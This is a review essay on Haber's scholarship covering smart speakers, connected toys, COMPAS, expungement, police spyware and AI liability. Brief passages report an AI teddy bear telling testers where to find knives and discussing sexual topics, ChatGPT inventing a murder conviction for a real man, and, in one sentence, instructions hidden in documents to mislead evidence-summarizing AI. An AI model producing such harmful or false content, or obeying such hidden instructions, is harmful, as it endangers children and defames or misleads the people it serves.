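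Haber's argument about secret activation is persuasive, but his line between always-on devices and others is unclear. He first counts the Echo as always-on because it must constantly listen for its wake word. Later he says that voice assistants are generally not always-on, because they don't collect data until someone activates them. His minimum rule would protect the Echo under the second definition but not the first. A clearer test would be whether the company had already received the data police want.

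The law professor Orin Kerr offers the best-known defense of the doctrine in *The Case for the Third-Party Doctrine* (2009). He argues that it keeps the balance between police and criminals steady as technology changes. A criminal who once had to meet an accomplice in public, where police could watch him, can now phone or use a company's service. If the Constitution protected everything he sent through the company, he could hide the part of the crime that used to be visible. He also argues that the doctrine gives police a clear rule, because they don't have to work out the history of each piece of information before collecting it.

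Haber cites Kerr's defense but doesn't explain it or answer it directly. Instead, he argues in general terms that people can't be expected to understand that everything their devices capture could reach the state. He fears that if they must accept this risk, they will live under almost constant surveillance as unconnected appliances disappear from the shops.

That reply works against Kerr's first argument in some cases. A couple talking in their bedroom are not using a speaker to do something they once did in public, so protecting their conversation doesn't give criminals a new way to hide what they do. Kerr's argument is stronger for a suspect who orders supplies through Alexa instead of buying them in a shop, where a clerk might have remembered him. Haber has no real answer to Kerr's point about clarity, and his shifting definition of "always-on" shows how hard it would be to write a clear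 replacement.

Haber and Kerr are closer on legislation. Haber cites Kerr's later argument that Congress should update the 1986 statutes, and his observation that stored data can reveal as much as live surveillance once companies store everything. They disagree mainly about how much courts should do before Congress acts.

### Toys that listen

Children are among the people least able to understand what a device collects. Haber (2018), in *Toying with Privacy*, warns that strangers may hack internet-connected toys, and that toy companies and other businesses may build records of what children say and ask for. Parents may also use the toys to monitor their children, which could damage their relationship. He fears that children who grow up with such toys will see constant surveillance as normal.

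A breach at the toy maker VTech had already exposed the personal information of over 6 million children, according to *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of Privacy Regulation* (2019), by Noah Apthorpe, Sarah Varghese and Nick Feamster. Germany had also banned My Friend Cayla, a talking doll, over security and spying concerns.

The main US law is the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA). It requires online services for children under 13 to get a parent's consent before collecting personal data and to keep that data secure. The FTC made explicit in June 2017 that the law covers connected toys. Haber accepts that it applies but argues that Congress designed it for websites. According to The Regulatory Review's *Can Privacy Regulations Outsmart Smart Toys?* (2022), he thinks toys are riskier because they give companies more data, more kinds of data and more access to the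 child. He recommends that companies collect only what a toy needs to function, and limit how long they keep the data and whom they share it with.

Apthorpe, Varghese and Feamster surveyed 195 parents and found that COPPA broadly matched their views about what toys should be allowed to collect. This suggests that the law's basic rules are sensible, but not that companies obey them. The researchers warned that COPPA may give parents a false sense of security, since toys that violate it remain on sale. Parental approval also does not resolve Haber's worry about parents who monitor their children, because COPPA relies on parents to protect their child's privacy and he thinks they sometimes threaten it.

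In *The Internet of Children* (2020), Haber says he would prefer a general privacy law for all industries, with an expanded COPPA as the fallback. COPPA covers services aimed at children and companies that knowingly collect children's data, so it can miss a speaker or television that the whole family uses. Haber had earlier called for recalibrating the law, but in this paper he doubts that this would help much.

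The FTC has since come close to Haber's proposals on retaining and sharing children's data. In 2023 it accused Amazon of violating COPPA by keeping children's Alexa recordings indefinitely, and Amazon agreed to pay $25 million. In January 2025 the agency completed an amended COPPA rule, and companies had until April 2026 to comply with most of it. The rule bars them from keeping children's data indefinitely, requires separate parental consent for most sharing with third parties, and adds voiceprints and other biometric identifiers to the definition of personal information. The law still doesn't cover a general-purpose service, such as a family speaker, unless its operator actually knows it is collecting a child's data.

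Toys with generative AI can say harmful things to children, a new danger that privacy law was not designed to address. In November 2025, the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund reported that Kumma, a teddy bear running on an OpenAI model, had told testers where to find knives and discussed sexual topics with them. A company could collect very little data, delete it promptly and still sell that bear, so children now need protection from harmful conversations as well as the limits on data collection that Haber proposes.

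### Cybersecurity for power, water and other essential systems

In *Cybersecurity for Infrastructure* (2017), Haber and Tal Zarsky ask how far governments should regulate the security of critical infrastructure, meaning systems, such as power grids, whose failure could weaken national defense, cause severe economic damage or kill people. The US and several other countries had mostly encouraged voluntary measures and intervened in only a few sectors.

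Haber and Zarsky first consider leaving security to the market with minimal government involvement. Companies may then invest too little in it. An electricity company, for example, loses revenue during a blackout but doesn't pay for most of the harm to hospitals, factories and households, so it has too little reason to prevent one.

*Cybersecurity for Infrastructure* then examines light measures to correct such failures. Governments can share information and expertise with companies, make them liable for harm after an attack, or offer other incentives. The paper judges all of these insufficient. Liability falls short because a company may be unable to pay for a disaster, and compensation can't restore lives.

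Under the more demanding model, government sets security standards in advance and enforces them. Haber and Zarsky warn that officials may know less than the companies they regulate, or come to serve the industry's interests. The system may also be secretive, infringe people's rights and concentrate too much authority in one place. They still propose a plan that goes beyond voluntary regulation and tries to balance these concerns, because they judge market failures to be the greater danger here. Their preference is easier to defend for a power grid than for a household appliance.

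Later events support their view that voluntary security has limits. In May 2021, a ransomware attack shut down Colonial Pipeline, a major US fuel pipeline. The Transportation Security Administration then replaced its voluntary approach to pipeline cybersecurity with mandatory directives.

### Companies as helpers of the state and as a check on it

In all four articles, private companies control something the public depends on, and their interests only partly match the public's. Makers of speakers and toys profit from keeping data, and infrastructure companies profit from spending less on security. Haber therefore doubts that companies will protect people without legal pressure. He mentions Apple as an exception because it deleted identifiable Siri recordings after six months, but he doesn't expect most of the market to follow.

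Haber also worries about companies that cooperate too readily with the state. Drawing on his earlier work with Niva Elkin-Koren, he describes partnerships in which companies voluntarily help investigators in return for legal immunity or other benefits. These partnerships can give police access that Congress never required. Some companies will refuse because they fear weakening their own security or losing customers, but users may not find out about the cooperation, and then they can't punish a company for it.

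Companies sometimes protect their users better than the law does, as Amazon did when it refused to hand over Bates's recordings. Haber's reforms would make people less dependent on such refusals, but they would still be needed because when police ask for data in secret, the company is usually the only party that can object before police get it.

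## Generative AI in criminal justice, online criminal records and blame for harm done by machines

Haber's newest project, RecodingJustice, shifts his focus from the data that police collect to the documents that police, lawyers and judges write. It covers generative AI at every stage of criminal justice, from crime prevention to the rehabilitation of former prisoners. A five-year European Research Council grant funds the project, according to the Haifa Center for Law & Technology's *New Grant*.

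*How generative AI is changing criminal justice*, the project's entry in the EU research database CORDIS, lists the familiar dangers of AI as bias, opacity and lack of accountability. It claims that generative AI adds new ones, such as hallucinations (facts the software invents) and large-scale manipulation.

A language model can invent facts in text that reads like an officer's account of an arrest or a lawyer's account of a precedent, and a reader who wasn't there can't tell which parts are made up. A risk score can also be wrong, but it is a number that a judge knows is a forecast. The claim about manipulation is harder to assess because the entry gives no concrete case. It might include hiding instructions in a document to mislead the software that summarizes the evidence.

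### Official tools and informal use

RecodingJustice distinguishes tools that an institution adopts from tools that its staff use on their own initiative. According to CORDIS, regulation of official tools is inadequate and informal use often goes unnoticed.

In late 2025, police in Heber City, Utah, were testing two programs that draft reports from body camera recordings. One draft stated that an officer had turned into a frog, because the software had picked up the film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. The error did no harm because nobody would believe it, but a mistake such as attributing a suspect's words to a witness would be much easier to miss.

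In November 2025, federal judge Sara Ellis issued an opinion on immigration agents' use of force in Chicago. She noted body camera footage of an agent who gave ChatGPT a brief description of an encounter and several images, then asked it to write the narrative for a report. Ellis wrote that this undermined the agents' credibility and might explain why their reports didn't match the video. The agent apparently wasn't using ChatGPT as part of an official program.

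Since January 2026, California has required police to disclose when they used AI to write a report and to keep the AI's first draft. A department can check this fairly easily for a program it bought, since the program can log each use, but it has no such log when an officer pastes in AI text from a private account. Ellis learned about the Chicago agent only because a camera was running.

The project will compare Brazil, Israel, the Netherlands and the United States. These countries have different criminal procedures, and the Netherlands is also subject to the EU's AI Act, so comparing them may show which problems come from the technology and which from local law.

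As of July 2026, Haber's publication list at the University of Haifa identified no work as a product of RecodingJustice. A 2025 book on generative AI that he co-wrote, *Academic AI*, concerns scholarly work. The project's claims are therefore still hypotheses. The two American cases show that both kinds of use occur, but Haber's planned case studies will have to show how common these uses are and how often they change the outcome of a case.

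### The dispute over COMPAS

Criminal courts used predictive software long before chatbots. Risk assessment tools estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again, based on factors such as criminal history. The Center for Justice Innovation, a US nonprofit, treats them as a warning about newer AI.

The best-known example is COMPAS, which scores defendants' risk from 1 to 10. A Wisconsin judge who had seen Eric Loomis's high-risk scores sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't properly challenge a formula its developer kept secret. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him. It let judges consider COMPAS scores if the scores did not determine the sentence, and required written warnings about the tool's limits.

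That same year, journalists at ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their later arrest records. Among defendants with no new arrest within two years, COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who were arrested again, it had rated 48% of white defendants and 28% of Black defendants as low risk.

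Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a score meant roughly the same thing for both races. Among defendants rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again. By this measure, a judge has no reason to read a high score differently for a Black defendant.

Both sides' figures are correct. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues in 2016, and Alexandra Chouldechova in 2017, proved that if the groups have different rearrest rates, a tool can't meet all of these fairness standards at once unless it predicts perfectly.

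Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 defendants. In A, 500 will be arrested again, and in B, 300 will. In each group, a tool labels as high risk 60% of those who will be arrested again, and 60% of its high-risk labels are correct.

- In A, it catches 300 people. Since those are 60% of its high-risk labels, it must label 500 people in total, including 200 who will have no new arrest. That is 200 out of 500, or 40%.
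- In B, it catches 180 people and labels 300 in total, including 120 who will have no new arrest. That is 120 out of 700, or about 17%.

The general formula, in Chouldechova's proof, is:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

Here *p* is the share of the group with a new arrest, *v* is the share of high-risk labels that turn out to be correct, and *c* is the share of future arrestees whom the tool labels high-risk. If *v* and *c* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the false positive rates must also differ.

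This proof shows that Northpointe could not simply have removed every disparity, but it doesn't show that COMPAS was fair. Someone still has to decide which errors matter most, and if the score is used to help decide who goes to jail, there is a strong case for giving weight to the number of people wrongly labeled dangerous. The data also record arrests rather than crimes, so heavier policing of Black neighborhoods would make *p* overstate the difference in behavior.

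In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that COMPAS predicted reoffending correctly about 65% of the time, roughly as often as people recruited online with no criminal justice expertise. A simple formula using only age and number of prior convictions did about as well. This weakens the case for using a secret commercial formula, though a court that drops COMPAS still has to rely on judges, whose error rates are mostly unknown.

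### A duty to report bias

Haber's main proposal on biased algorithms applies far beyond courts. In *Bias Notification Duty*, Haber and Stern (2024) mention criminal sentencing alongside hiring, housing and marketing as areas where algorithms influence or dictate decisions. They argue that companies often correct a biased result privately, so society never learns what the bias revealed.

Haber and Stern imagine a programmer who tests an image search engine by typing "pilot" and finds mostly pictures of men. She adjusts the results to show more women and people of different races. Users now see a fairer picture, but nobody asks why most pilots are men, and only the programmer knows there was a question to ask. The cause might be discrimination by airlines or the fact that many pilots come from the military, where most personnel are men.

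Under their proposal, the law would require companies and their employees to report any algorithmic bias they discover to a public body similar to the Federal Trade Commission. That body would study whether the result was really biased, what caused it and what effects it had. It would then notify the people affected, other companies that might have the same problem, researchers and the public. It would also tell the company how and when to fix the algorithm.

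COMPAS shows how hard it would be to define what triggers this duty. ProPublica described the difference in false positives as bias, while Northpointe denied that its tool was biased. A company in Northpointe's position could honestly conclude that it had nothing to report, and the public body could settle the question only if it heard about the disparity. A duty to report specified differences in error rates would work better, because a company would have to disclose them even if it thought they were justified.

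The duty could also discourage companies from looking for bias, since they would have to report only the bias they found. Haber and Stern acknowledge that companies have weak incentives to share sensitive data, and they want companies to be able to disclose bias without fear of liability. That may produce more reports, but a prisoner notified that a biased score had contributed to his sentence might be unable to sue the company responsible. He would also need a way to reopen the sentence, which a notice alone doesn't give him.

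Letting the public body decide when to fix the bias carries a similar risk. A court shouldn't keep using a faulty risk score for another month while officials study the cause, even if a search engine can keep showing too many male pilots for that long. For criminal justice, the better rule would be to suspend or correct the tool immediately and preserve the old version for study.

Haber and Stern present the duty as a starting point that needs more scrutiny before anyone enacts it. The duty's most useful feature for criminal justice is notice to affected people, because defendants often have no other way to learn that a tool was faulty.

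### Why sealing a record may not be enough

*Digital Expungement* (2017) deals with information that Haber wants fewer people to see. Expungement is the legal sealing or erasing of a criminal record, usually so that an old case doesn't keep someone from finding work and housing. Lageson and Corda's *Chasing a Clean Slate* (2024) traces US expungement policy back to the 1950s and finds that privacy was at first an unspoken basis for rehabilitation policies.

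The state can seal only its own copy of a criminal record. Suppose police arrest a woman for shoplifting and publish her booking photo. A mugshot website copies it, a data broker adds the arrest to its files, and a local newspaper runs a short story. Five years later, a court expunges the case and closes its file, but an employer who searches her name can still find the other copies. *Digital Expungement* (2017), the Berkman Klein Center's notice for a talk Haber gave at Harvard, also lists social media and legal research websites among the places where such information survives.

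US law regulates data brokers to some extent, with rules on the accuracy of criminal records and what they may be used for. Haber considers these rules insufficient and thinks policymakers have largely overlooked the rest of the internet. Murray (2021), in *Newspaper Expungement*, agrees that expungement law doesn't apply to private parties who hold the information, and compares the resulting problem to whack-a-mole.

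The obvious remedy, requiring websites to delete expunged records, raises a First Amendment problem. In *Cox Broadcasting Corp. v. Cohn* (1975), a father sued a television station for naming his daughter, who had been raped and murdered. The reporter had found her name in court records. The Supreme Court ruled for the station, and Communications Lawyer (2015) explains that the decision firmly established a right to report accurately what public court records contain. New America's *There's No Such Thing as Expunging a Criminal Record Anymore* applies the same principle to websites and concludes that forcing them to remove public records would violate the First Amendment.

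Haber accepts most of this objection. He thinks measures that take effect after publication are both unconstitutional and unrealistic, so he wants states to limit what they make public in the first place, through a "graduated approach" to the openness of criminal records. The limits would be narrowly tailored to rehabilitation through expungement. A state might, for instance, withhold booking photos until conviction, or give employers less access than courts and police.

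*Cox* itself supports this approach, because the Court said that states wanting to protect privacy in court proceedings should avoid putting private information in public documents. But the Court has also recognized a First Amendment right to attend criminal trials, so a state generally can't keep a prosecution secret to make later expungement easier. Haber's approach is easier to defend legally for mugshots and bulk data than for what happens in open court.

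Limiting public access to criminal records would also make it harder for journalists to find out whom police arrest and how prosecutors treat them, and for families to locate detained relatives. Arguments about racial bias in facial recognition and COMPAS depend partly on these records too. A state could reduce the harm by giving researchers data without names, but that wouldn't help a reporter investigating one suspicious arrest.

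Haber overstates the problem when he writes that rehabilitation in the US has become nearly impossible without legal intervention. J.J. Prescott and Sonja Starr studied expungement in Michigan and reported in 2020 that recipients' wages rose by more than 22% within a year, compared with their earlier wage trend. Some of that gain may reflect who applies, but it suggests that official sealing still helps a good deal, probably because many employers rely on formal background checks. Prescott and Starr also found that only 6.5% of eligible people obtained expungement within five years of becoming eligible, so for most people the immediate obstacle was getting the official record sealed.

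Generative AI has since added a problem that limiting or expunging public records can't solve, because chatbots can invent crimes that appear in no record. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man with no criminal record. ChatGPT had described him as a convicted murderer of two of his sons, and had mixed this false claim with true details about his family and hometown.

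### Police malware

Police can also obtain private information by hacking a device. In *The Law of the Trojan Horse*, Haber (2024) examines police use of malware, software that secretly gives its operator access to a phone or computer. In 2019, writing about connected devices, he had suggested that hacking might damage security less than a built-in backdoor. By 2024 he wanted an almost absolute moratorium on police hacking until legislators regulate it.

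Haber's main example comes from Israel, where a journalist reported in 2022 that police had for years used Pegasus, spyware that can infect a phone without its owner clicking on anything. It gave them access to stored data and live communications. They used it on various suspects under secretive court orders, relying on a wiretap law that predated such tools. Haber argues that existing US rules on searches, stored data and wiretaps could authorize much the same practice, although Congress never designed them for it.

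Haber concedes that, on the available evidence, US police have made only limited use of malware, mostly to identify people involved in child sexual abuse material on the dark web, which people reach through anonymizing software. His argument is therefore partly hypothetical. That is enough to show a gap in the law, but it makes the case for a halt harder to judge. A ban could protect many people from a practice that may not yet be widespread, but a badly drafted exception could stop investigations that have few alternatives.

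Haber would allow police hacking in some circumstances rather than ban it permanently. He wants rigorous oversight, partly through technical controls, and a clear line around uses that the law should never permit. Technical controls make sense because a warrant's limits do little if the software copies the whole phone. A tool that could collect only the messages named in the warrant would enforce those limits.

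His concern about the United States looks less hypothetical now. Lawfare describes a report that the Israeli company Paragon had sold its Graphite spyware, allegedly for use by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. It also notes that two official Israeli inquiries found that police had used Pegasus in ways that broke the law, so court orders evidently did not keep them within their powers.

### Crimes in virtual worlds

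In *The Criminal Metaverse*, Haber (2024) asks how criminal law should treat harm in immersive virtual worlds, including theft, fraud, stalking, harassment and sex crimes. Much of this needs no new theory, since stealing money through an avatar is still theft. The hard cases are acts that cause no physical injury but may affect the victim's nervous system much as a conventional crime would.

In January 2024, British newspapers reported that police were investigating a virtual reality gang rape of the avatar of a girl under 16. Most definitions of rape and sexual assault require physical contact, and nobody had touched her body, but she was reportedly distressed in much the same way as a victim of a physical attack. Haber describes some conduct of this kind as in "superposition", meaning that its legal status is not yet settled, and proposes ways to assess the harm.

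His strongest premise is that the mind may not be able to tell a virtual attack from a real one. With current headsets, users usually can, because they know where they are and can take the headset off. But the law already punishes threats and harassment without physical contact, so legislators could create a lesser offense for severe virtual abuse, without calling it rape, before virtual reality is perfectly realistic.

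Haber expects the companies that run virtual worlds to make and enforce many of the rules, with some matters left to the state. Companies can remove an abusive user much faster than a court can. But they may ignore abuse by profitable users or punish people without a fair hearing, and a user who loses an account can often open another.

### Whether a machine can commit a crime

Haber has not developed a theory of criminal liability for robots or AI, and his University of Haifa publication list contains no article devoted to the subject. *The Criminal Metaverse* is about crimes in virtual worlds, *The Law of the Trojan Horse* is about police malware, and the 2019 report he wrote with Karni Chagal for a UN commission is about AI in the public sector.

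Other scholars disagree about who should bear the blame. Gabriel Hallevy argues that an AI system can itself be criminally liable if it performs the prohibited act and has the mental state the offense requires, which for many offenses he reduces to functional forms of knowledge and intention. He points out that the law already convicts corporations, which have no bodies or feelings. Sabine Gless, Emily Silverman and Thomas Weigend reply that criminal punishment expresses moral blame, which makes little sense for a machine that can't reflect on its conduct or understand why it is being punished. They focus instead on the people who build and operate the machine, and would hold operators liable for failing to take reasonable measures to control its risks. The comparison with corporations only partly supports Hallevy, because a fine on a corporation costs its owners money and gives its managers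 a reason to change, whereas an AI system usually has no assets and may not respond to punishment at all. But focusing on people can leave nobody criminally liable when a system causes harm that no careful person could have foreseen. Gless, Silverman and Weigend accept that result for some harms because society also benefits from the machines.
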